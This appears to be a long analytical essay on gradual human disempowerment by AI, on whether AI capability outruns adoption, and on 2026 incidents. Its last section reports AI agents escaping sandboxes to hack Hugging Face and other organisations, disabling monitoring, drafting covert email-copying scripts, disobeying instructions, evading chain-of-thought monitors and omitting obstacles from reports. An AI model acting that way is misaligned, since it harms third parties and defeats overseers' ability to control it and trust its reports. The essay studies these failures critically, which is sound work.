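Tom Davidson published *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that all the income would go to human owners unless AI systems could own property. He sees no reason why competition should lead to AI systems owning property, since a person can let them make money for him without ever checking on them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, he adds, companies could make more copies until those wages fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

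Davidson thinks ownership would help people keep power elsewhere. AI might produce most films and ideas, but people would have the money, so they would decide which ones sold. People who fell for addictive or harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

But secure property does not by itself stop selection. Suppose people and an AI lineage that can own property both earn a return of 100% a year, but the lineage reinvests everything and people spend half. The lineage's wealth then doubles each year while people's wealth grows by 50%, as in the last row of the table, although nobody has broken a law or taken anything. People could avoid this by spending a smaller share of their returns as they got richer. After ten years they would have 58 times their original wealth and could live very well on a small fraction of the return. Property law therefore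 prevents the decline in people's share of wealth if they save almost as much of their returns as the lineage does, but only delays it if they spend a large part.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, and that people would have to rely on the state more. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. He is right, but wages give people something to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to.

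Kulveit also doubts that formal authority would continue to bring real power. The British government still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but monarchs now have very little say in them, though they once had a lot. Another commenter objected that English kings lost power through conflict rather than gradually. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to their predecessors. On that reading, the history of monarchy supports the fear of a violent takeover better than it supports gradual disempowerment. It also suggests that people with formal power fight to keep it, as Davidson expects the leaders of states and AI companies to do.

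Davidson disputes that everyone would lose power, but not that most people would. He finds the argument much more convincing as an explanation of how a few owners, executives and officials could end up in control without planning to. As in AI-Dystopia, the middle outcome would survive only if later generations could remove these people from power.

He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved technical alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critch is far more worried. In a 2024 post quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the large gap between them shows that the evidence so far does little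 to settle the question.

### If AI turns out to be aligned

A reader of Raemon's post complained that it left out many optimists' expectation that nobody will ever find a proven solution to alignment but AI systems will turn out aligned anyway. Raemon replied that he wasn't arguing against this position. If it is right, and the systems stay aligned as they copy and modify themselves, the decay would never happen, because no lineage of AI systems would aim to push people aside.

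Kulveit thinks people could lose power even with ordinary alignment, where AI systems do what their developers want and settle conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He says a government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the officials nominally in charge would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. Davidson asks why those officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's own stated aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's scenario is most plausible for institutions that their leaders already can't control, and less plausible for a president whose truthful adviser warns her that she is about to become a figurehead.

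Much depends, then, on AI systems that don't seek power but aren't quite aligned either. Davidson doubts this would last. Millions of AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people would have years to work on alignment, and he expects them either to steadily improve it or to be too misaligned to make much progress. Barak reasons similarly about successive versions of a model.

Davidson then made the best case he could for the view he doubted. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several power blocs. People who refuse to use slightly misaligned AI fall behind those who accept it, even when the AI puts more than 99% of its effort into worthless aims of its own. Users adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought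 change on this scale was unlikely. He noted that culture often changes radically because older generations die, and that advanced medicine might make such deaths much rarer.

### Resistance and coordination

These stories contain little opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their independence organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Europe, China and the United States also have different institutions, so AI would spread through them at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence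 could by itself cause enough upheaval to redirect AI's development before superintelligence exists.

This is a good criticism of the idea that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker one of the idea that it would eventually happen. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A region that resisted AI could fall behind one that didn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. Jedlička also accepts that some paths still end in disempowerment, and that it could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Unless resistance wins lasting limits on AI, it only delays disempowerment, and a violent conflict could itself bring muddling through to an end.

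Davidson is more hopeful because gradual disempowerment would by definition unfold slowly. A takeover may leave no time to respond once the danger is obvious, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and use AI to help correct it. This applies the argument for muddling through to the slowest threat it faces. The argument holds only while people can still overrule the systems they depend on, and Christiano expects them to lose that ability. Davidson's suggestion that most work on the problem can wait is therefore risky, because people may understand the problem best only after they can no longer act on it.

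AI could also help its owners reach an agreement. Davidson notes that only a few states and companies lead the field, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that truthful AI advisers could show each of them where the race was heading. Verification may be the hardest part. One country's AI would need to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to know that it would keep a promise, but no government wants a rival's AI looking through its secrets, especially if that AI is unverified too.

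Raemon thinks superintelligent systems probably could coordinate to stop selection, and he would count that as a solution. But they would have to do it early. If they waited a year, that could feel like hundreds or thousands of years to generations of faster minds, and the survivors might no longer care about anything worth protecting. Any safeguard they set up would also have to stay stronger than every lineage it policed, without preventing all worthwhile change.

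A permanent authority of that kind would prevent the decay altogether, but it would also end the multipolar world that Barak and others rely on to keep any one power in check. A weaker agreement that states kept repairing as AI lineages found ways around it would be closer to muddling through. Even at the fast growth rates in the table, a lineage that held 1% of the world's resources when it broke the agreement would need about eight years to reach 9%. The agreement could survive many breaches if its members noticed each one within those years and were still willing to act together.

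## Whether AI capability is outrunning adoption

People need years to notice a danger and act on it, and how many years they get depends on how fast AI improves and how fast organisations put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, and they count on having that time to fix problems. But if AI improves much faster than organisations adopt it, far stronger systems could arrive while most offices are still learning to use the old ones.

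### Two intervals from one starting point

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how fast AI capability and adoption would advance. He gives the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of existing by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then estimates how long after that AI's arrival several other events would happen.

| Event | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance it takes less than | 75% chance it takes less than |
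|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could produce a century of new technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander leaves one cell of the table empty because he expects other changes to have made the idea of adoption obsolete by then.

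In the first two rows, superhuman AI takes four years at the median and adoption takes ten, so Alexander concludes that in most futures superhuman AI arrives before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading. His numbers support only a modest majority. Superhuman AI comes first about 65% of the time if we assume the two intervals are independent, spread the probability evenly within each range, and treat cases where both take over ten years as equally likely to go either way. In the other 35%, AI does half of knowledge work before it surpasses the best people.

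A superhuman system in a laboratory doesn't end the middle outcome if people can still shut it down. Alexander's median for the point of no return is ten years, the same as for adoption, because he thinks an AI would have to be widely deployed, or far more intelligent, before nobody could stop it. His medians leave roughly six years in which superhuman AI exists and people could still refuse it. In his most likely scenario, AI reaches the starting point in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. So even someone who expects AI capability to outrun adoption can expect a middle outcome for another ten years or more.

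The order of the medians would reverse if superhuman AI took more than two and a half times as long as Alexander thinks, or if adoption took less than four years. He gives reasons why either might happen. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. Surpassing geniuses may also take much longer than matching professionals, because training data are scarcer at the highest levels of human ability and AI can be brilliant at one part of a job and useless at another.

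He bases his estimate of adoption time on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. He halves that because AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure. Regulation accounts for most of the chance of a long delay, though it delayed even Waymo's robotaxis by only about five years. AI might also organise its own adoption, but an AI that could do so would probably be well on its way to superhuman ability, so this is a weak reason to expect adoption to outpace capability.

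Raghuram Rajan's column in Mint describes two pressures that don't depend on AI becoming more capable. The first is that laboratories need revenue to pay for training. Anthropic has started a joint venture called Ode that places its own engineers inside ordinary companies, which would speed up adoption. The second is that many American politicians want to pause approvals for new data centres. Rajan expects a pause to slow progress, by leading investors to limit what laboratories spend on developing models, and to make AI more expensive to use. A pause would therefore slow both capability gains and adoption, and nobody can say in advance which it would slow more.

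All of these numbers are guesses. Alexander calls his estimate for the point of no return "hand-wavey" and says that recursive self-improvement is one of the biggest blank spots in his model. The race he describes hasn't started, since no AI can yet do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. People can already measure how fast organisations adopt weaker systems and whether those systems are speeding up research on their successors.

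### How far adoption has got

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. Both figures come from the same question, which asks about AI in any business function. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. Much of the increase between the old series and the new one comes from the change in wording.

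If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it will reach half in about three and a half years. Either would be quick for a general-purpose technology. But a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, which is far from AI doing half of the firm's work. The survey also gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank, so it is a poor guide to how much of the economy's work involves AI.

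In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Big companies appear to be spreading agents faster than they are earning money from them. The history of the electric motor would lead one to expect this lag, but it could also occur because the agents aren't very good. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and the share could stay flat even if profits from AI grew at the firms that already had some.

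Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else about making software. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the old time, and releases rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. To raise them further, AI would have to improve at design, testing and deciding what to build, which it may well do. But the missing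 downloads reflect a different limit, users' attention, which better software tools do not increase.

Researchers are also losing their best way of measuring these effects. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did real tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it could not fill the control group because many developers would no longer work without AI. METR believes that AI now makes programmers more productive but can't reliably measure by how much with that design. Developers' refusal to work without AI is strong evidence of adoption, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence of productivity,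 because the programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Users and revenue

Growth in users and sales looks much less like the electric motor. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million in October. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that early in 2026 it was on pace to grow eightfold in a year. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd's main question was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it supplied most of the revenue.

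The latest revenue figures are unaudited, and most come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and in September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Together they equal roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. That is a very large sum for such young companies, but small compared with the wages of the people whose work AI might do.

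If revenue kept growing eightfold a year, $135 billion would become about $69 trillion in three years, more than half of what the world now produces annually. Revenue growth therefore has to slow soon, even if adoption goes well. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic's growth had picked up again after it released a new model. A few weeks later, in a November interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why growth was slowing when AI progress seemed to have doubled. Quarterly changes like these are weak evidence of whether capability is outrunning adoption.

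Customers spend more on AI than most would spend on a toy, but revenue doesn't measure how far their organisations have changed. A company can spend heavily on AI for its programmers while its claims department works as before. New users also don't necessarily use new abilities. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI's improvements to its models increasingly made no difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions the older models already answered well enough. For such users, capability has outrun adoption because they have no use for the extra capability.

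### What the companies report about their own research

The case for a fast takeoff depends on what happens inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a serious weakness, and leading a piece of work doesn't mean that the company as a whole gets results any sooner. Anthropic reported at the time that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

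OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result itself.

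Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), they were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That would be like roughly quadrupling the research staff if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but the count includes days that agents spend on dead ends. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, from the same material, that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI without it getting noticeably better at their work.

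Measures of code have a similar problem. Thomas Kwa tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers, though he warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the company's output of code. A bigger rise means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now use more code for each idea. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post describes the second pattern, saying that AI lets the team try out more product ideas in code, and more easily, but that good ideas turn up about as often as before.

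In November OpenAI published a measure that depends less on how staff spend their day. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI showed how the perplexity of its base models had improved over the years and urged rivals to publish theirs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it before they train a model for particular tasks, which makes it harder to game by training the model for a benchmark. If every company published it, outsiders could see whether base models were improving faster than before, but not how much of the improvement came from AI doing research.

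### Two independent tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether AI can do research on its own. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor based what they wrote about AI research in August on these two cases.

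Two papers are a very small sample, and people who already have an answer to a question may judge other answers harshly. The result still fits the evidence from software releases rather well. AI does the part of the job that has a clear specification and struggles to decide what is worth doing or whether a finding means anything. The result doesn't show that AI fails to speed up research, because a laboratory can leave those decisions to people and give agents the rest.

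METR, which had criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence, examined that possibility from the inside. Its criticism came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small and badly framed and people judge their own productivity poorly. It added that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all of the work.

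Anthropic then let METR see internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including scores for unreleased models, training compute, and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main statistical result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

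The lower end of that interval is well above 1, so on this index the acceleration is hard to dismiss as noise. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This answers a doubt from June, when Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the sudden jump in Anthropic's scores with its Mythos model might be a temporary gain from extra compute. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR called that number very uncertain and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

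This is a larger effect than most people expected. METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's staff overestimated it, saying in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. If individuals really were 12 times as productive while the company moved twice as fast, most of the gain would be lost within Anthropic too.

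The finding of a doubling doesn't directly contradict what Anthropic had reported in September, because METR had later data and included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in spring 2026 followed by progress at the usual speed. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

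METR's conclusions rest on evidence that the public can't read. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply, in which he agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. METR accepts free access to AI companies' models but takes no payment from them. It is about as independent as anyone with this kind of access can be, but the public still has to trust its judgement.

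METR warns that its index may overstate general AI progress because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. It adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, it says automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

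### Against the scenario's timetable

Zvi considers METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the comparison is less clear than this suggests because the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. If AI caused 80% of the rise in the overall pace from 1 to 2, it alone raised the pace to about 1.8, ignoring any help it gave before October 2025. The scenario splits progress evenly between algorithms and compute, so algorithmic progress would have to run at about 2.6 times its old speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8).

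The scenario has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.6 in October 2026 is roughly on schedule. METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5 to 4.2, which the scenario reaches between early 2026 and just after March 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. The evidence is therefore compatible with progress that is on the scenario's schedule or well behind it.

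Several forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines. According to Zvi's *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline now has the intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano told Patel in November that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He said his view had shifted in the previous two months because of how well AI was doing research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of the results from METR and Anthropic. His forecast is a serious judgement by someone who has thought about the subject for a long time, but it isn't further evidence for the acceleration, because it already takes METR's report into account. It also implies about a two-thirds chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year, even if developers don't slow down. Zvi, who is very worried, thinks that people have updated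 too much and should also be ready for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

### What would tell the two sides apart

In November 2025, a year before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds strong artificial general intelligence, and that such an AI would not be normal at all if it arrived and spread in the near future. They therefore disagree much more about when strong AI will arrive and how fast things will move around that time than about what today's AI is doing to the economy.

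Both sides expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon and thought it might still fail at mundane tasks people find easy. So neither a record test score nor a chatbot's failure at a simple task shows which side is right. Slow adoption doesn't either, since a survey finding that 22% of firms use AI is consistent with *AI 2027*.

A more useful observation would be whether AI can do research that specialists accept, on questions nobody has neatly specified for it. If a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' test gave the same result with the models of 2028, the loop would still depend on human judgement, which doesn't double every few months. If experts began to accept most of the work, one of the last clear limits inside the laboratory would be gone.

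It is also unclear whether the pace of research will keep rising after it has doubled. Doubling a laboratory's speed by giving its staff excellent assistants is a large but one-time gain, whereas in a feedback loop each improvement speeds up the next, so the multiple keeps rising. A single reading of about two fits either case. Benjamin Todd, in a forecast quoted by Zvi, extended Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic's own models did the rating for that index, and work that needs more judgement may be harder to hand over.

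The evidence at the end of 2026 favours the view that AI capability is outrunning adoption. At Anthropic, progress on tasks with checkable answers is now about twice as fast as before. Meanwhile, the share of American firms using AI at all is rising by about six percentage points a year, and most large companies see no effect on profit. Alexander estimates four years between AI that can do most knowledge jobs and AI that surpasses the best people. If the doubled pace lasted and extended to the rest of intellectual work, that gap would shrink to about two years, unless his estimate already allowed for part of the speed-up. The adoption figures give no reason to expect a similar reduction in the ten years he estimates for diffusion.

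The evidence does not yet favour the claim that AI improvement has begun to feed on itself. The claim rests on a single estimate from one company, with a wide margin of error and most of the supporting evidence redacted, and AI systems came out behind in the best outside test of open-ended research. If METR or a similar group measures Anthropic again in late 2027 and still finds about twice the old pace, the middle period will be shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor expect but could still last many years. If the pace is four or five times the old one, most organisations will never finish adopting the AI they are buying now.

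## Whether partial fixes kept up with failures in 2026

AI companies also need time to repair their own systems. In 2026, agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. The companies paused some of their work, tightened their controls and started again, all while competing for customers and investors. The year was a small trial of muddling through under competition, and it can be judged by the four conditions drawn from Wentworth (seeing a failure, surviving it, understanding it and correcting it in time).

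### What went wrong, and when anyone noticed

In July OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and that an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack. In its August investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and judged that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

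The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, noticed unusual activity on its own side only three days later, on 19 July.

IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that the case set off a series of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. The website was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion happened in June, but the developer didn't find it until August and told the government in September. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

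| Incident | Event | Discovery | Correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic halts external hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Fourth case disclosed in September, other unauthorised acts in October |
| Agent enters Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Developer tells the government in September | Companies admit to cases involving American government sites |
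| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run waits until 28 August | New containment failure on 20 September |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Wider pause; restart on 1 October without internet access | Email incident disclosed on 18 November |

The last column lists later failures of a related kind, which may have had different causes. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covers Anthropic's fourth case. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes the October disclosure, in which Anthropic's agents were reported to have sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to.

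Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports incidents at other developers too. It describes an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit that involved Google's Gemini agents, and it reports that Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called its cases isolated. Signal had to make the repair, though it doesn't build the agents or decide what they may do. It blocked screenshots of its app, a fix that its president, Meredith Whittaker, described as incomplete.

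### How much people could see

Outsiders learned about most of these failures only when a company chose to disclose them. By 10 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their incidents went further than they had first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

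California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges in the lawsuit that company officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. Smalley quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major laboratory had identified it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

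Discovery seems to have become faster, from months for the spring cases to five days or less in September. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the companies were looking for failures after July. But the comparison favours recent months, because as of December the record contains only autumn failures that people found quickly. A November incident that took as long to find as the Medicare one would not come to light until January.

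Monitoring, which is supposed to reveal new failures, also failed. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both reports, which appear in Bonta's complaint, as summarised in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

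The public also faced false alarms. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. Investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. According to IBTimes UK, neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence of AI involvement. If a senior official can't tell an AI incident from an ordinary computer failure, even a large and visible AI failure might not give people a clear warning.

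### Surviving the failures and understanding them

Nobody appears to have died in any of these incidents, and the damage was small by the standards of ordinary cybercrime. OpenAI said the July intrusion exposed limited private data but didn't affect Hugging Face's customer data or interrupt its services. People could still stop the agents once they noticed them. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks companies have already had significant losses of control. He told the Hindustan Times' summit that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Even on his account, the loss was temporary and the world easily survived it.

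OpenAI's understanding of its failures was weaker. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in a training run reached the public internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company had relied on that assumption even after spending part of the summer investigating how agents got out of a sealed environment. As with the nuclear false alarms, repairing one fault did not prevent the next.

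A partial fix for one danger may have created another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, some weeks earlier, one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Lindblom expected watchdogs to catch such side effects, but only OpenAI could have caught this one.

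In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. This correction before release is the year's best example of repair, though it also shows the limits of repair. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

OpenAI had not clearly fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card (OpenAI's safety report for the release), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back version 6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so version 6.2 may still be much better than the cancelled 6.1.

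According to the same card, the new model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Zvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests more often should score better on them even if it behaves no better elsewhere. His argument is sound if recognising a test makes a model behave better, which is likely but hard to measure.

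### How fast the companies corrected, and what had resumed by December

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, 36 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and that the company moved resources to safety work. The second pause was wider and came within a week of the September failure. It stopped all training, testing and tool use involving the company's most capable models.

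That pause was also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the failure, and barred its most advanced models from the internet while they trained. Around the time of the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had invited people to look for weaknesses, so the process worked, but the findings also mean that the September repair left weaknesses that outsiders could find quickly.

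Anthropic's corrections followed a similar course. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It went on to release Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Then on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security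 and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

By early December, OpenAI had replaced its cancelled model and was training again, while Anthropic was selling new models and waiting to train their successor. The companies corrected individual faults in days or weeks, but none had stopped long enough to find out why capable agents kept going beyond their instructions.

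### What competition did to the fixes

In February, before most of these incidents, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions under which it will build and release models. In the old policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new one, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so competition weakened this fix.

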